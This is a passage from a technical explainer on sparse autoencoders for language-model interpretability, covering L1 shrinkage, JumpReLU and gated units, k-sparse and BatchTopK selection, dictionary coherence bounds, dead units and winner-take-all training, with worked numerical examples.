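The derivative with respect to a is −2(g − a) + λ, which is zero at a = g − λ/2. If g is less than λ/2, this would be negative, and the best allowed activation is zero. So the optimum is

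a = max(0, g − λ/2)

This function is the soft threshold. It sets weak activations to exactly zero and subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from all the others. (The amount was λ in the locally competitive algorithm because that method halves the squared error.)

The zeros appear because the penalty's slope stays at λ however small the activation is. If we penalized a² instead, the slope would approach zero as the activation did, the optimum would be g/(1 + λ), and a weak activation would shrink but never reach zero.

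The subtraction from surviving activations is called shrinkage. It is the same for every unit only if the active units' vectors are perpendicular. Two active units each lose λ/3 if their vectors are 60 degrees apart and λ if they are 120 degrees apart.

The blog post *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same constant loss and tests for it in 2,048-unit autoencoders, one for each layer of the small language model Pythia-70M. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84 to 89% as long as the inputs, but in the sixth they were 99.5% as long.

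Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than the input even without any bias, so a short reconstruction doesn't prove shrinkage. They therefore measured how much rescaling the reconstructions needed to minimize the error. Reconstructions from L1-trained autoencoders did need scaling up, and needed more of it when λ was larger.

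Shrinkage seems easy to undo after training. The blog post describes a test that gave each unit an adjustable scale factor and continued training without the penalty, keeping the encoder fixed so that the same units stayed active. Adjusting the scale factors and the decoder reduced the squared error by 9% and removed 24% of the damage to the language model's predictions caused by replacing the original activations with reconstructions. The corrections mostly fit the theory, with weakly active units needing more scaling, but they also depended on how often a unit was active, which the one-unit formula doesn't predict.

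### Why L1 only approximates L0

What we want to limit is L0, the number of active units. Suppose we could penalize that directly in the one-unit problem. Leaving the unit off costs an error of g². Turning it on costs λ whatever its activation, so the best choice is then a = g, with no error. The unit should be active only if g² exceeds λ, i.e. if g is greater than √λ. This is a hard threshold, which doesn't shrink anything. In the table, I've set λ to 0.4 for L1 and 0.04 for L0, so that both thresholds are 0.2:

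| Strength of the feature | Activation with L1 | Activation with L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers use L1 because the count of nonzero activations is hard to train on. A small change in an activation usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

L1 and L0 can rank two codes differently by sparsity. A code with one active unit at 3 has an L1 norm of 3, while a code with ten active units at 0.1 has an L1 norm of 1. Averaged over the training set, the L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the units' average activations, so units P and Q above add the same amount to it, although Q is active half as often.

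An autoencoder can lower its L1 penalty just by rescaling its weights. If we halve the encoder's weights and biases and double the dictionary vectors, the activations and the penalty halve, but the reconstruction and L0 stay the same. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the length of the dictionary vectors at 1, or multiply each activation by the length of its dictionary vector before adding it to the penalty.

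The coefficient λ also does not set a particular number of active units. That number varies from input to input, and researchers can measure its average only after training, so a researcher who wants an L0 of 50 has to train several autoencoders with different values of λ. A k-sparse autoencoder avoids this by fixing the number in advance.

### Separating whether from how much

A ReLU unit's offset affects both whether the unit is active and how large its activation is. Suppose that a unit's weighted input is 1 or 2 when its feature is present, depending on the feature's strength, and 0.3 when the feature is absent but others overlap with it. To silence the unit when its feature is absent, training has to lower the offset by 0.3, which also reduces the correct activations to 0.7 and 1.7. Rescaling can't correct both, because multiplying by 1/0.7 restores the 1 but turns the 2 into about 2.4.

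The gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues splits the two jobs:

gate = 1 if w·x + b > 0, otherwise 0

size = ReLU(s(w·x) + b′)

activation = gate × size

The gate determines whether the unit is active, and the size determines how strongly. Both use the same weights w, so the only extra numbers each unit needs are the positive scale s and a second offset.

The sparsity penalty should affect only the gate, but the gate is a step function with no useful gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply an L1 penalty to the positive part of w·x + b, the quantity that opens the gate. They also require these values to reconstruct the input through a copy of the decoder, so that the gate learns to open for features that matter. This extra task doesn't update the real decoder, so the shrunken values can't influence the dictionary. When they let it update the decoder, performance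 got worse.

Gated autoencoders showed almost no shrinkage, and at many of the sites tested they needed about half as many active units as standard autoencoders for a comparable reconstruction. Gated autoencoders use 50% more computation, so the standard autoencoders in the comparison had 50% more units to compensate.

Shrinkage accounts for only a small part of this gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a standard autoencoder, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a new scale and offset for each unit's activation. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the gated autoencoder. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) got a similar result by keeping the set of active units fixed and searching for their best activations. The activations of L1-trained autoencoders rose on average, as expected after shrinkage,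 but this closed only part of the gap to k-sparse autoencoders. So an L1 penalty probably also leads to worse dictionary directions or a worse choice of active units, which rescaling can't fix.

### JumpReLU

A gated unit with shared weights is equivalent to a unit with a single weighted input u and a threshold θ above zero:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, otherwise 0

In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 would set the 0.3 to zero and leave the 1 and the 2 unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train such units with an actual L0 penalty, λ times the number of active units.

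The gradient problem returns because a tiny change in θ almost never changes the loss on a single input. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly. Raising θ slightly switches the unit off for the few inputs just above the threshold, which adds some reconstruction error and lowers the penalty by λ for each of them. If the error rises by more than the penalty falls, the threshold should come down; otherwise it should go up. Training estimates this balance from the inputs whose u falls in a narrow window around θ. The penalty adjusts only the thresholds, while the other weights are trained only to reduce reconstruction error.

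On activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B, autoencoders with about 131,000 JumpReLU units reconstructed better than gated ones at the same average L0, and at least as well as k-sparse ones. They also had more units that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did. These units were fewer than 0.06% of the total and tended to be less interpretable, but their presence shows that penalizing the number of active units per token doesn't ensure lifetime sparsity.

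Better reconstruction also did not clearly make the units more interpretable. Five people rated units from all three designs without knowing which design each unit came from, and the ratings were similar.

### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the plain L1-trained autoencoder was mostly a baseline, but penalties were still in use. Google DeepMind had announced in *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs* that it would release hundreds of JumpReLU autoencoders, and *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses the same design with an L0 penalty. In January 2025, Anthropic described a version in its Transformer Circuits Thread that replaces the L0 count with a tanh function of each activation. This function rises steeply near zero and then levels off, so it penalizes large activations little more than moderate ones. In this version, the gradient estimate at the jump also adjusts all the weights,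 not just the thresholds.

None of these designs is clearly best for practical purposes. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that gated and JumpReLU autoencoders offer a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, but cites earlier work that found no definite winner on downstream tasks.

One still has to search for the penalty coefficient that gives the desired number of active units (L0). Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty on the squared relative gap between L0 and a chosen target, which brings L0 close to the target without a search. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, 2024) reports reconstruction comparable to JumpReLU's from a method that has no penalty and sets the average number of active units directly.

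In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still list the need to tune λ as a weakness of penalty-based designs. In their tests on GPT-2 Small with 12,288 units, the normalized error was 0.064 for ReLU, 0.050 for JumpReLU, 0.129 for gated and 0.010 for k-sparse autoencoders.

I wouldn't rank the designs from these results. The gated error rose from 0.078 to 0.489 as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 24,576 units, and the k-sparse error fluctuated between about 0.01 and 0.06. In contrast, Gao and colleagues found gated autoencoders comparable to k-sparse ones and clearly better than ReLU ones. Differences in tuning could explain much of the disagreement.

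Wang and colleagues' own method had an error of 0.004 in the same test. It also applies a soft threshold, subtracting the same amount from every unit's score and setting negative results to zero, but it chooses the threshold for each input so that the activations sum to 1. It uses neither a penalty nor a fixed k.

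## How does a k-sparse autoencoder work?

A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations for each input. This makes every code sparse without a sparsity penalty, so training minimizes only the reconstruction error. However, selecting by size can pick the wrong units when dictionary vectors overlap, and training doesn't update units that are never selected.

### One training step

Makhzani and Frey use tied weights, meaning that the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix, so each unit i has a single vector dᵢ. For each training input, the algorithm has four steps:

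1. Compute zᵢ = dᵢ·x + bᵢ for every unit.
2. Keep the k largest of these numbers and set the others to zero.
3. Reconstruct the input as the sum of the surviving zᵢdᵢ, plus an offset, and compute the squared error.
4. Adjust the vectors of the surviving units to reduce the error.

Selecting the k largest activations is the only nonlinearity, as there is no ReLU or sigmoid. All inputs that select the same k units therefore go through the same linear map.

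For example, a k-sparse autoencoder with four units, offsets fixed at zero and k = 2 might receive the input x = (1, 0, 0.5), which equals d₁ + 0.5d₃.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| True strength | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output before selection | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Output after selection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

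This input was not built from d₄, but d₄ overlaps with d₁ enough to give unit 4 a higher activation than unit 3. The reconstruction is therefore d₁ + 0.6d₄ = (1.36, 0.48, 0), with a squared error of 0.61. Units 1 and 3 would have reconstructed the input perfectly.

Training can correct this. Because the weights are tied, the gradient for a surviving unit has one part from the decoder and one from the encoder:

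2zᵢ(x̂ − x) + 2[dᵢ·(x̂ − x)]x

With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves d₁ to about (0.86, −0.10, 0.06) and d₄ to about (0.44, 0.74, 0). Unit 4's output for the same input is now 0.44, which is less than unit 3's 0.5, so the algorithm selects units 1 and 3 and the error drops to 0.07. Unit 3 had not been selected before the step, so it received no gradient and did not change; it is selected now only because unit 4's output fell.

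### Keeping more units at test time

After training, Makhzani and Frey used the codes as features for a classifier, keeping the αk largest activations instead of k. They chose α, which is at least 1, on validation data. The best settings were k = 25 and α = 3 for handwritten digits, and k = 150 and α = 2 for photographs of toys, so the classifier received 75 and 300 active units per image. In the example above, α = 1.5 would keep three units, and unit 3 would be among them from the start. The looser rule improved classification slightly, possibly because it keeps features that narrowly missed the top k.

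There is less room to change k after training when the goal is reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that the error kept falling for values slightly above the original k, then got substantially worse. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to k. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with 4k active units and given one eighth of the weight, removed the problem but made reconstruction at the original k slightly worse.

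The choice of α also affects how the units can be interpreted. With α = 3, the average unit is active for three times as many inputs as during training, and the additional inputs activate it more weakly. A description of a unit that is accurate when k units are active may therefore be inaccurate when 3k are active.

### Derivation from iterative thresholding

Makhzani and Frey derive their algorithm from a method for finding sparse codes with a known dictionary. They call it iterative thresholding with inversion and credit it to Maleki (2009), in *Coherence Analysis of Iterative Thresholding Algorithms*. It starts from a code of zeros and repeats two steps:

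- **Support estimation:** compute z + Wᵀ(x − Wz), where the columns of W are the dictionary vectors and z is the current code, and pick the k largest entries. The support is this set of units.
- **Inversion:** find the activations of those k units that minimize the squared error, and set all the others to zero.

In the first round, z is zero, so the method picks the k largest entries of Wᵀx, as the autoencoder does. In the example, it picks units 1 and 4. Inversion then gives them activations of 1 and 0, because d₁ alone accounts for everything in x that these two units can reconstruct. This leaves a residual of (0, 0, 0.5). In the second round, the scores are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, so the method picks units 1 and 3, which reconstruct x perfectly.

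The autoencoder stops after the first support estimation. It replaces the exact inversion, which requires a lot of computation, with a single gradient step. That step moves the encoder weights towards the least-squares solution and the dictionary towards a better fit.

However, one set of encoder weights can't perform the inversion for every support. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are 60 degrees apart. If only unit 1 is active, its least-squares activation is d₁·x. If both units are active, it is (4/3)(d₁ − ½d₂)·x. Tied weights give d₁·x in both cases, so when both features are present with strength 1, both activations are 1.5. They are too large, whereas an L1 penalty makes activations too small.

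Modern versions don't tie the weights during training, which gives the encoder some freedom to compensate. When Gao and colleagues searched for better activations, they found that those of k-sparse autoencoders didn't increase on average. The search still reduced the error noticeably, so the activations the encoder computed in one pass were not optimal.

### When does one pass select the right units?

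The first support estimate went wrong in the example because d₄ overlapped with d₁. The usual measure of overlap is the dictionary's coherence, μ, the largest absolute inner product between any two of its vectors when all are scaled to length 1. It is 0 when all the vectors are perpendicular and 1 when two of them are identical or opposite. Makhzani and Frey prove that one pass is enough if the coherence is low.

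**Theorem.** Suppose x = Wz, where exactly k entries of z are nonzero and all of these are positive. Number the units so that z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ … ≥ zₖ are the active ones. If

kμ ≤ zₖ / (2z₁)

then the k largest entries of Wᵀx belong to the k active units.

**Proof.** The output of unit i is its own strength zᵢ plus interference, which is the sum of (dᵢ·dⱼ)zⱼ over the other active units j. Each inner product is between −μ and μ, and each strength is at most z₁.

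An active unit receives interference from the k − 1 other active units, so its output is at least zₖ − (k − 1)μz₁. An inactive unit receives only interference, from all k active units, so its output is at most kμz₁. By the assumption, 2kμz₁ ≤ zₖ, so zₖ − kμz₁ ≥ kμz₁. If μ is positive, the lower bound for active units is greater than zₖ − kμz₁, because it subtracts only k − 1 interference terms. Every active unit's output is therefore larger than every inactive unit's. The same is true if μ is zero, because there is no interference.

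With three active units of strengths 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the condition is 3μ ≤ 0.6/2, so μ can be at most 0.1. At μ = 0.1, the weakest active unit outputs at least 0.6 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.42, and no inactive unit outputs more than 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24. The margin is wide because the theorem's condition replaces every strength with z₁. With the actual strengths, any μ below 0.6/4.2, or about 0.14, is enough.

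The condition is harder to meet when strengths vary, because it depends on the ratio zₖ/z₁. If the weakest feature is a tenth as strong as the strongest, kμ has to be at most 0.05. Repeated thresholding works much better when strengths are unequal. Maleki proves that a version without the inversion step finds the right units whenever k is less than 1/(3.1μ), whatever the strengths. Unequal strengths only increase the number of rounds, which grows roughly with the logarithm of their ratios.

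### The theorem at modern scale

The activations of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions. A dictionary 32 times as wide has 73,728 vectors, and a dictionary of that size can't have very low coherence. When N vectors of length 1 share M dimensions, their squared inner products average at least 1/M, if the average includes each vector's product with itself. This is one of the Welch bounds, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies to the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Removing the N self-products, all equal to 1, leaves a minimum for the remaining average, and the largest overlap can't be smaller than that average allows. The result, as stated in *Sparse Solution of Underdetermined Linear Equations via Adaptively Iterative Thresholding* (2013), is

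μ ≥ √[(N − M) / (M(N − 1))]

For 73,728 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, this gives μ ≥ 0.0205. So even with the best possible dictionary and equally strong features, the theorem covers at most 24 active units. This limit falls to 12 if the weakest feature is half as strong as the strongest, and to 2 if it is a tenth as strong. Researchers commonly set k to 32, 64 or more, which exceeds even the limit of 24.

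Most dictionaries are also far from the best possible one. If the 73,728 directions were random, the largest overlap would be around 0.13, and the theorem would cover three active units of equal strength.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is very pessimistic here because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that they all add to the error. With random directions, a typical overlap is about 1/√2304, or 0.02, and positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If 40 features are present with strength 1, the interference on another unit has a standard deviation of about √(40/2304) = 0.13. The largest output among the 73,688 inactive units will then be roughly 0.57, and the smallest among the active ones roughly 0.72. One pass will therefore usually select the right 40 units, although the theorem guarantees this for only three. This rough calculation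 assumes that the features are equally strong and their directions unrelated, and neither is likely to be true in a language model.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) proves a more basic limit for on/off features with added noise. If a feature's vector is neither parallel nor perpendicular to some other feature's vector, no function of a single projection w·x + b can give the correct probability that the feature is present for every input, because a single projection can't do all the explaining away. The proof doesn't strictly apply to a k-sparse autoencoder, where whether a unit is active also depends on the other units' outputs. But it depends only on how those outputs rank, and in the first example that ranking favored the wrong unit.

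### Does convergence show that the dictionary is incoherent?

Makhzani and Frey then argue that training satisfies the condition without explicitly enforcing it. They reason that as training converges, the dictionary reconstructs the inputs from the units the encoder selects, so the selection must be succeeding. They conclude that "the learnt dictionary must be sufficiently incoherent."

This doesn't follow, because the theorem shows that low coherence leads to correct selection, and the argument needs the converse. With k = 1, for instance, selection is correct whenever μ is even slightly below 1, because the true unit outputs z₁ and no other unit outputs more than μz₁. Similarly, the dictionary from the second section that stored every training input reconstructs perfectly, yet it contains two nearly identical vectors if two inputs are similar.

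Good reconstruction does not show that a k-sparse autoencoder has selected the true units. Nelson and colleagues demonstrate this with their proof about equally accurate encoders.

Trained dictionaries do contain vectors that nearly coincide. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a coherence of about 0.99 in k-sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, and 1.000 to three decimals on the larger Llama 3.1 8B. These autoencoders hadn't converged to zero error (on Llama they explained between 51% and 66% of the variance). They therefore don't refute the argument, which assumes such convergence, but no one reaches zero error on a language model.

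Coherence can also overstate how much a dictionary's vectors overlap, because one close pair is enough to make it high even if every other pair is nearly perpendicular. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore uses the Babel function, which adds up a vector's overlaps with a group of others and takes the largest total. This suits the theorem better, since the proof depends on the total interference from the active units, and kμ is only an upper bound on that total.

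Most pairs of dictionary vectors do seem to overlap little. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) plots their inner products for several autoencoders trained on vision models and finds them concentrated near zero for the standard designs. Its explanation, which is close to Makhzani and Frey's, is that an encoder that selects units by one projection works better if the vectors don't interfere, so training favors such vectors. That seems right as a tendency, though a minority of the vectors could still be near-duplicates.

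Some of the high coherence is probably also harmless. Nelson and colleagues cite a finding that k-sparse dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite vectors, because activations can't be negative and a direction that varies both ways needs two units. Such a pair has a coherence near 1, but when only one unit is active, the other's output is strongly negative, so the encoder won't select it by mistake.

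### A missing factor of one half

Makhzani and Frey also cite Donoho and Elad (2003) for the claim that the sparsest code is unique if k ≤ 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the coherence. This bound appears to lack a factor of one half, and Maleki gives it as ½(1 + 1/μ).

Four unit vectors in a plane, at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, are a counterexample to the version without the half. The closest pairs are 30 degrees apart, so μ = 0.87 and 1 + 1/μ = 2.15, which would make codes with two active units unique. But the input (1, 1) is both the sum of the first and last vectors and 0.73 times the sum of the middle two. No single vector reconstructs it, so it has two different sparsest codes.

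The half arises because uniqueness requires the spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent dictionary vectors, to be greater than 2k. If a weighted sum of s vectors is zero, the other s − 1 vectors must cancel the one with the largest weight. Each can contribute at most μ times that weight, so (s − 1)μ ≥ 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. The bound on k is half of this. Makhzani and Frey may have mistaken the bound on the spark for the bound on k.

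For the 73,728-vector dictionary, the correct bound guarantees uniqueness up to 24 active units at best, while the printed bound would give 49. The error doesn't affect the support-recovery theorem, because its proof doesn't use uniqueness.

### Dead units

Since only the k winners receive a gradient, a unit that doesn't win for any input stops learning. Makhzani and Frey observed this when they trained on handwritten digits with k = 15. In the first few passes through the data, the algorithm assigned units to groups of similar images, much as a clustering algorithm does. In later passes, it selected and reinforced the same units, and the others never changed.

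They solved this by lowering k steadily from 100 to 15 over the first half of training and keeping it at 15 for the second half. With 1,000 units, 10% of them learned from each image at the start and 1.5% at the end, so every unit had a reasonable chance of learning a feature before the constraint tightened.

Dead units are a worse problem in the much wider autoencoders trained on language models. Gao and colleagues count a unit as dead if it hasn't been active in 10 million tokens. When they trained autoencoders with about 2 million units and k = 32 on GPT-2 Small, up to 90% of the units died without countermeasures. They mainly used two methods to reduce the number of dead units.

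One option is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. The weights start out tied, as in the original algorithm, but training can then change them separately. A plausible reason this helps is that each unit's contribution initially points towards the inputs that activate it, so selecting that unit tends to reduce the reconstruction error from the first training step.

The other remedy for dead units is an auxiliary loss that gives them a gradient. The main reconstruction leaves an error e = x − x̂. The method takes the dead units with the largest activations before selection (typically 512 of them) and uses them to reconstruct e. It then adds the squared error of this second reconstruction to the loss, with a small weight, typically 1/32. Suppose units 2 and 3 in the first example were dead. The error there was (−0.36, −0.48, 0.5), and unit 3, with an activation of 0.5,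 would contribute (0, 0, 0.5). This would reduce the squared error from 0.61 to 0.36, and unit 3 would receive a gradient even though it was not selected for the main reconstruction. The auxiliary loss increases computation by about 10%.

When Gao and colleagues used both fixes, only 7% of the units were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million units and was trained on GPT-4's activations. The 90% and 7% figures aren't a controlled comparison, because they come from different language models and dictionary sizes. But Gao and colleagues also tested the fixes separately on GPT-2 Small and found that these two accounted for most of the reduction in dead units.

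In 2026, Chaudhry and colleagues found similarly high rates in Llama autoencoders trained without an auxiliary loss, where between 80% and 88% of the 131,072 units were dead. They attribute this to overlapping dictionary vectors and propose a penalty-based method that reduced the share to between 39% and 55%. Reconstruction was clearly worse, however. At about 32 active units, their method explained 20% of the variance, compared with 51% without it. Because they left out the auxiliary loss, which is the standard remedy for dead units in k-sparse autoencoders, the comparison doesn't show that their method would beat a k-sparse autoencoder trained with one. They also trained on only about 400 million tokens and acknowledge that some units may represent things too rare to have come up often enough.

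### The rest of the training recipe

Gao and colleagues' version, usually called TopK, differs from the 2013 algorithm in a few other ways. They scale every input to length 1 and subtract a learned offset before encoding. After each training step, they rescale the dictionary vectors to length 1. Unlike training with an L1 penalty, TopK doesn't need such a constraint, but they keep it because it slightly lowers the error. They also add a ReLU after the selection, which makes no visible difference because the k largest outputs are almost always positive.

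A k-sparse autoencoder without an encoder offset is equivalent to one with JumpReLU units that share a threshold. This threshold changes with each input so that exactly k units exceed it, which means it lies between the kth and (k + 1)th largest outputs for that input.

This recipe has become a standard starting point. Nelson and colleagues used it for all their models and say that accuracy and consistency across runs depend heavily on such details. Even so, the reconstructions lose a lot of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of their 16-million-unit autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

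### BatchTopK: a shared budget

A fixed k gives every input the same number of active units, regardless of how many it needs. If k = 32, a word fragment that carries little information still gets 32 active units, some of which probably represent nothing in particular, while a complicated fragment also gets only 32. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and suggest constraining the average number of active units per input instead.

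BatchTopK pools all the activations from a batch of n inputs and keeps the n × k largest. The table shows a batch of two inputs with k = 2.

| | Activations before selection | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 5, 0.4 | 5 |
| Input B | 3, 2.5, 2, 0.2 | 3, 2.5 | 3, 2.5, 2 |

Both methods keep four activations. If the dictionary vectors are perpendicular and keeping every activation would reconstruct the inputs exactly, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded activations. This error is 4.14 for TopK and 0.30 for BatchTopK, because TopK keeps the 0.4 and discards the 2.

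*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of penalties. Limiting the number of active units is like penalizing each one. TopK in effect sets a separate per-unit penalty for every input, just large enough to leave k units active, whereas BatchTopK uses the same per-unit penalty for the whole batch. In the table, BatchTopK's cutoff is between 0.4 and 2. An L0 penalty with λ = 1 would have the same effect, since its hard threshold is √λ = 1.

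Selecting across a batch makes the code for an input depend on the other inputs in the batch, which is a problem after training. Bussmann therefore switches to a fixed threshold at test time. For each of several batches, one records the smallest positive activation that survived the selection (2 in the table), and the threshold is the average of these values. Every unit then works like a JumpReLU unit with this shared threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this method.

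The number of active units now averages about k only if new inputs resemble the training data. An input whose activations are all just below the threshold gets no active units. The method also depends on activations being comparable across inputs. Doubling the length of an input vector makes its activations larger (twice as large, if the offsets are zero), so it may get more active units without being any more complicated.

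Bussmann tested BatchTopK on activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 32 active units per input, it reconstructed the activations of both models better than TopK and degraded the models' predictions less. The number of active units ranged from one to more than 80. One cluster of inputs with very few active units came from the marker that opens every text. This marker carries almost no information, so it makes sense to use few units on it.

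BatchTopK reconstructed better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small and damaged the model's predictions less. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed better at every sparsity tested, but k = 16 was the only one at which it damaged the predictions less. Bussmann didn't test whether BatchTopK's units were interpretable, but expects them to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are similar.

TopK sets how many units are active for each input, and BatchTopK sets the average number per input, but neither limits how often any one unit is active. In the k-sparse autoencoders that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M with k = 128, a tenth of the units accounted for 86% of the total activation.

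## How does a winner-take-all autoencoder differ?

Makhzani and Frey's second design, the winner-take-all autoencoder, controls how often each unit is active but does not fix how many units are active for each input. They posted the paper in 2014 and revised it in 2015.

### Selecting inputs for each unit

For each training batch, the algorithm has four steps:

1. The encoder, typically a stack of ReLU layers, computes the activation of every unit for every input in the batch.
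2. For each unit separately, the algorithm keeps the largest few per cent of its activations across the batch and sets the others to zero.
3. A linear decoder reconstructs each input from the activations that are left.
4. The reconstruction error adjusts the weights only through those activations.

With batches of 100 inputs and a rate of 5%, each unit keeps its activations for five inputs per batch. An autoencoder with 2,000 units, a size Makhzani and Frey used for handwritten digits, then has at most 100 active units per input on average. Because each batch serves as a sample of the whole training set, each unit in effect gets a threshold that its activation exceeds for about 5% of all inputs.

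The KL penalty was also meant to limit how often each unit is active, but it controls the unit's average activation. Winner-take-all selection fixes the frequency directly and has no coefficient λ to tune.

In their reply to reviewers, Makhzani and Frey explain that a unit is uninformative if it is active for every image or for none. A fixed activation rate is meant to prevent both. They also write that every unit learns from every batch however low the rate is, so they don't need to lower k gradually as they did for the k-sparse autoencoder.

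One reviewer pointed out that the rule only works if a unit is active. If a unit's ReLU outputs zero for the whole batch, its largest activations are also zero and it gets no gradient. So the rule can keep a unit from dying when other units always beat it, but not when its own offset is too low.

### Three rules on the same activations

The table shows three selection rules applied to the activations of four units on a batch of four inputs. Each rule keeps four of the sixteen activations, so the average L0 is 1.

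| Input | Activations of units 1 to 4 | One winner per input | One winner per unit | Four largest overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 1, 0 | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 0, 0 |
| B | 7, 2, 1, 0 | 7, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 6, 3, 5, 1 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0 |
| D | 5, 1, 2, 2 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A k-sparse autoencoder with k = 1 chooses one winner per input, so every input's code has one active unit, but some units may never win. For example, if one unit in a layer of four keeps winning for every input, the other three are dead.

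Choosing one winner per unit guarantees that every unit is active for exactly one input in four, so all four units learn. However, input A is the winner for two units and input B for none, so B has no code and the decoder outputs only the constant offset for it.

The BatchTopK rule, which keeps the four largest activations overall, fixes only the total number kept. In this batch, units 3 and 4 get no training and input D gets no code. Unit 2 gets trained only because of a single activation of 8. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) calls this an "activation lottery", in which units with rare but extreme activations are selected over units with more frequent but moderate ones.

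The BatchTopK rule has an advantage in reconstruction. Suppose, as in the earlier BatchTopK example, that the dictionary vectors are perpendicular and the full activations reconstruct the inputs exactly. The squared error is then 114 with one winner per input, 131 with one winner per unit and 75 with BatchTopK, which keeps the four largest activations overall. Under these assumptions no other choice of four activations gives a lower error, so guaranteeing that every unit or every input is included usually makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

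Inputs without a code should be rare in a large autoencoder. If 2,000 units each kept a random 5% of inputs, the chance that an input had no active units would be negligible. But each unit keeps the inputs that activate it most strongly, so an input that activates every unit weakly can be left with no active units.

Scaling also affects the two rules differently. Multiplying unit 4's activations by ten would make it the winner for inputs C and D under the first rule. It wouldn't change which activations survive under the second rule, which compares each unit's activations only across inputs. Under the second rule, doubling all of B's activations, as a higher-contrast version of the same image might, would let B replace A as the winner for unit 1.

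### Switching the constraint off

After training, Makhzani and Frey turn the selection off and use the encoder's ReLU outputs as the final code. In the table, this restores the original activations, 14 of 16 of which are nonzero, so the average L0 rises from 1 to 3.5. Unit 1 is active for every input. The ReLUs can still make the final code sparse, but they don't guarantee population sparsity or lifetime sparsity. Makhzani and Frey don't report how many units are active at this stage. For the convolutional version, they say they relaxed the constraint because doing so improved classification.

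Training also does little to suppress the activations that selection discards, since they receive no gradient from the reconstruction. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026, *Beyond the Hard Budget*) make this point about TopK autoencoders trained on vision models. They added an L1 penalty only to the unselected activations of every unit that was selected at least once in the batch.

The penalty made units more selective, as measured by a score for how similar a unit's most activating images are to each other. With k = 32, the average score rose from 0.346 to 0.474 for an image classifier and from 0.498 to 0.526 for the image-and-text model CLIP, with almost no change in reconstruction quality. Discarded activations can evidently be a problem even when the selection stays on, and they become part of the code when it is turned off.

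Giving each unit its own fixed threshold, instead of the shared one that BatchTopK uses, can preserve lifetime sparsity without a batch. In the table, thresholds of 9, 8, 5 and 2 would reproduce the training codes if activations equal to the threshold are kept. Each unit would then be active about as often on new data as in training, as long as the new data were similar to the training data.

### The convolutional version

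A fully connected autoencoder trained on images tends to learn the same edge many times, once for each position. A convolutional autoencoder avoids this by sliding a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image and recording how well it matches at each position. The results form a feature map, which here is the same size as the image. The decoder reconstructs the image by placing a copy of a second filter, scaled by the activation, at each active position and adding up the copies.

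Without a sparsity constraint, an autoencoder can reconstruct an image perfectly by copying it. An encoder filter with a single nonzero weight copies the image into its feature map, and a similar decoder filter copies it back. Makhzani and Frey found that dropout did not prevent this. They trained an autoencoder with 16 feature maps on photographs of house numbers, randomly switching off 20% of the inputs and 50% of the hidden units, and all 16 filters still learned to copy pixels. Each pixel then had 16 copies, and if each copy has an independent 50% chance of being switched off, all 16 are switched off only once in 65,536 times.

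The convolutional winner-take-all autoencoder has two selection steps:

- **Spatial selection:** for each image, keep only the largest activation in each feature map.
- **Lifetime selection:** for each feature map, compare these winners across the batch and keep only the largest few per cent.

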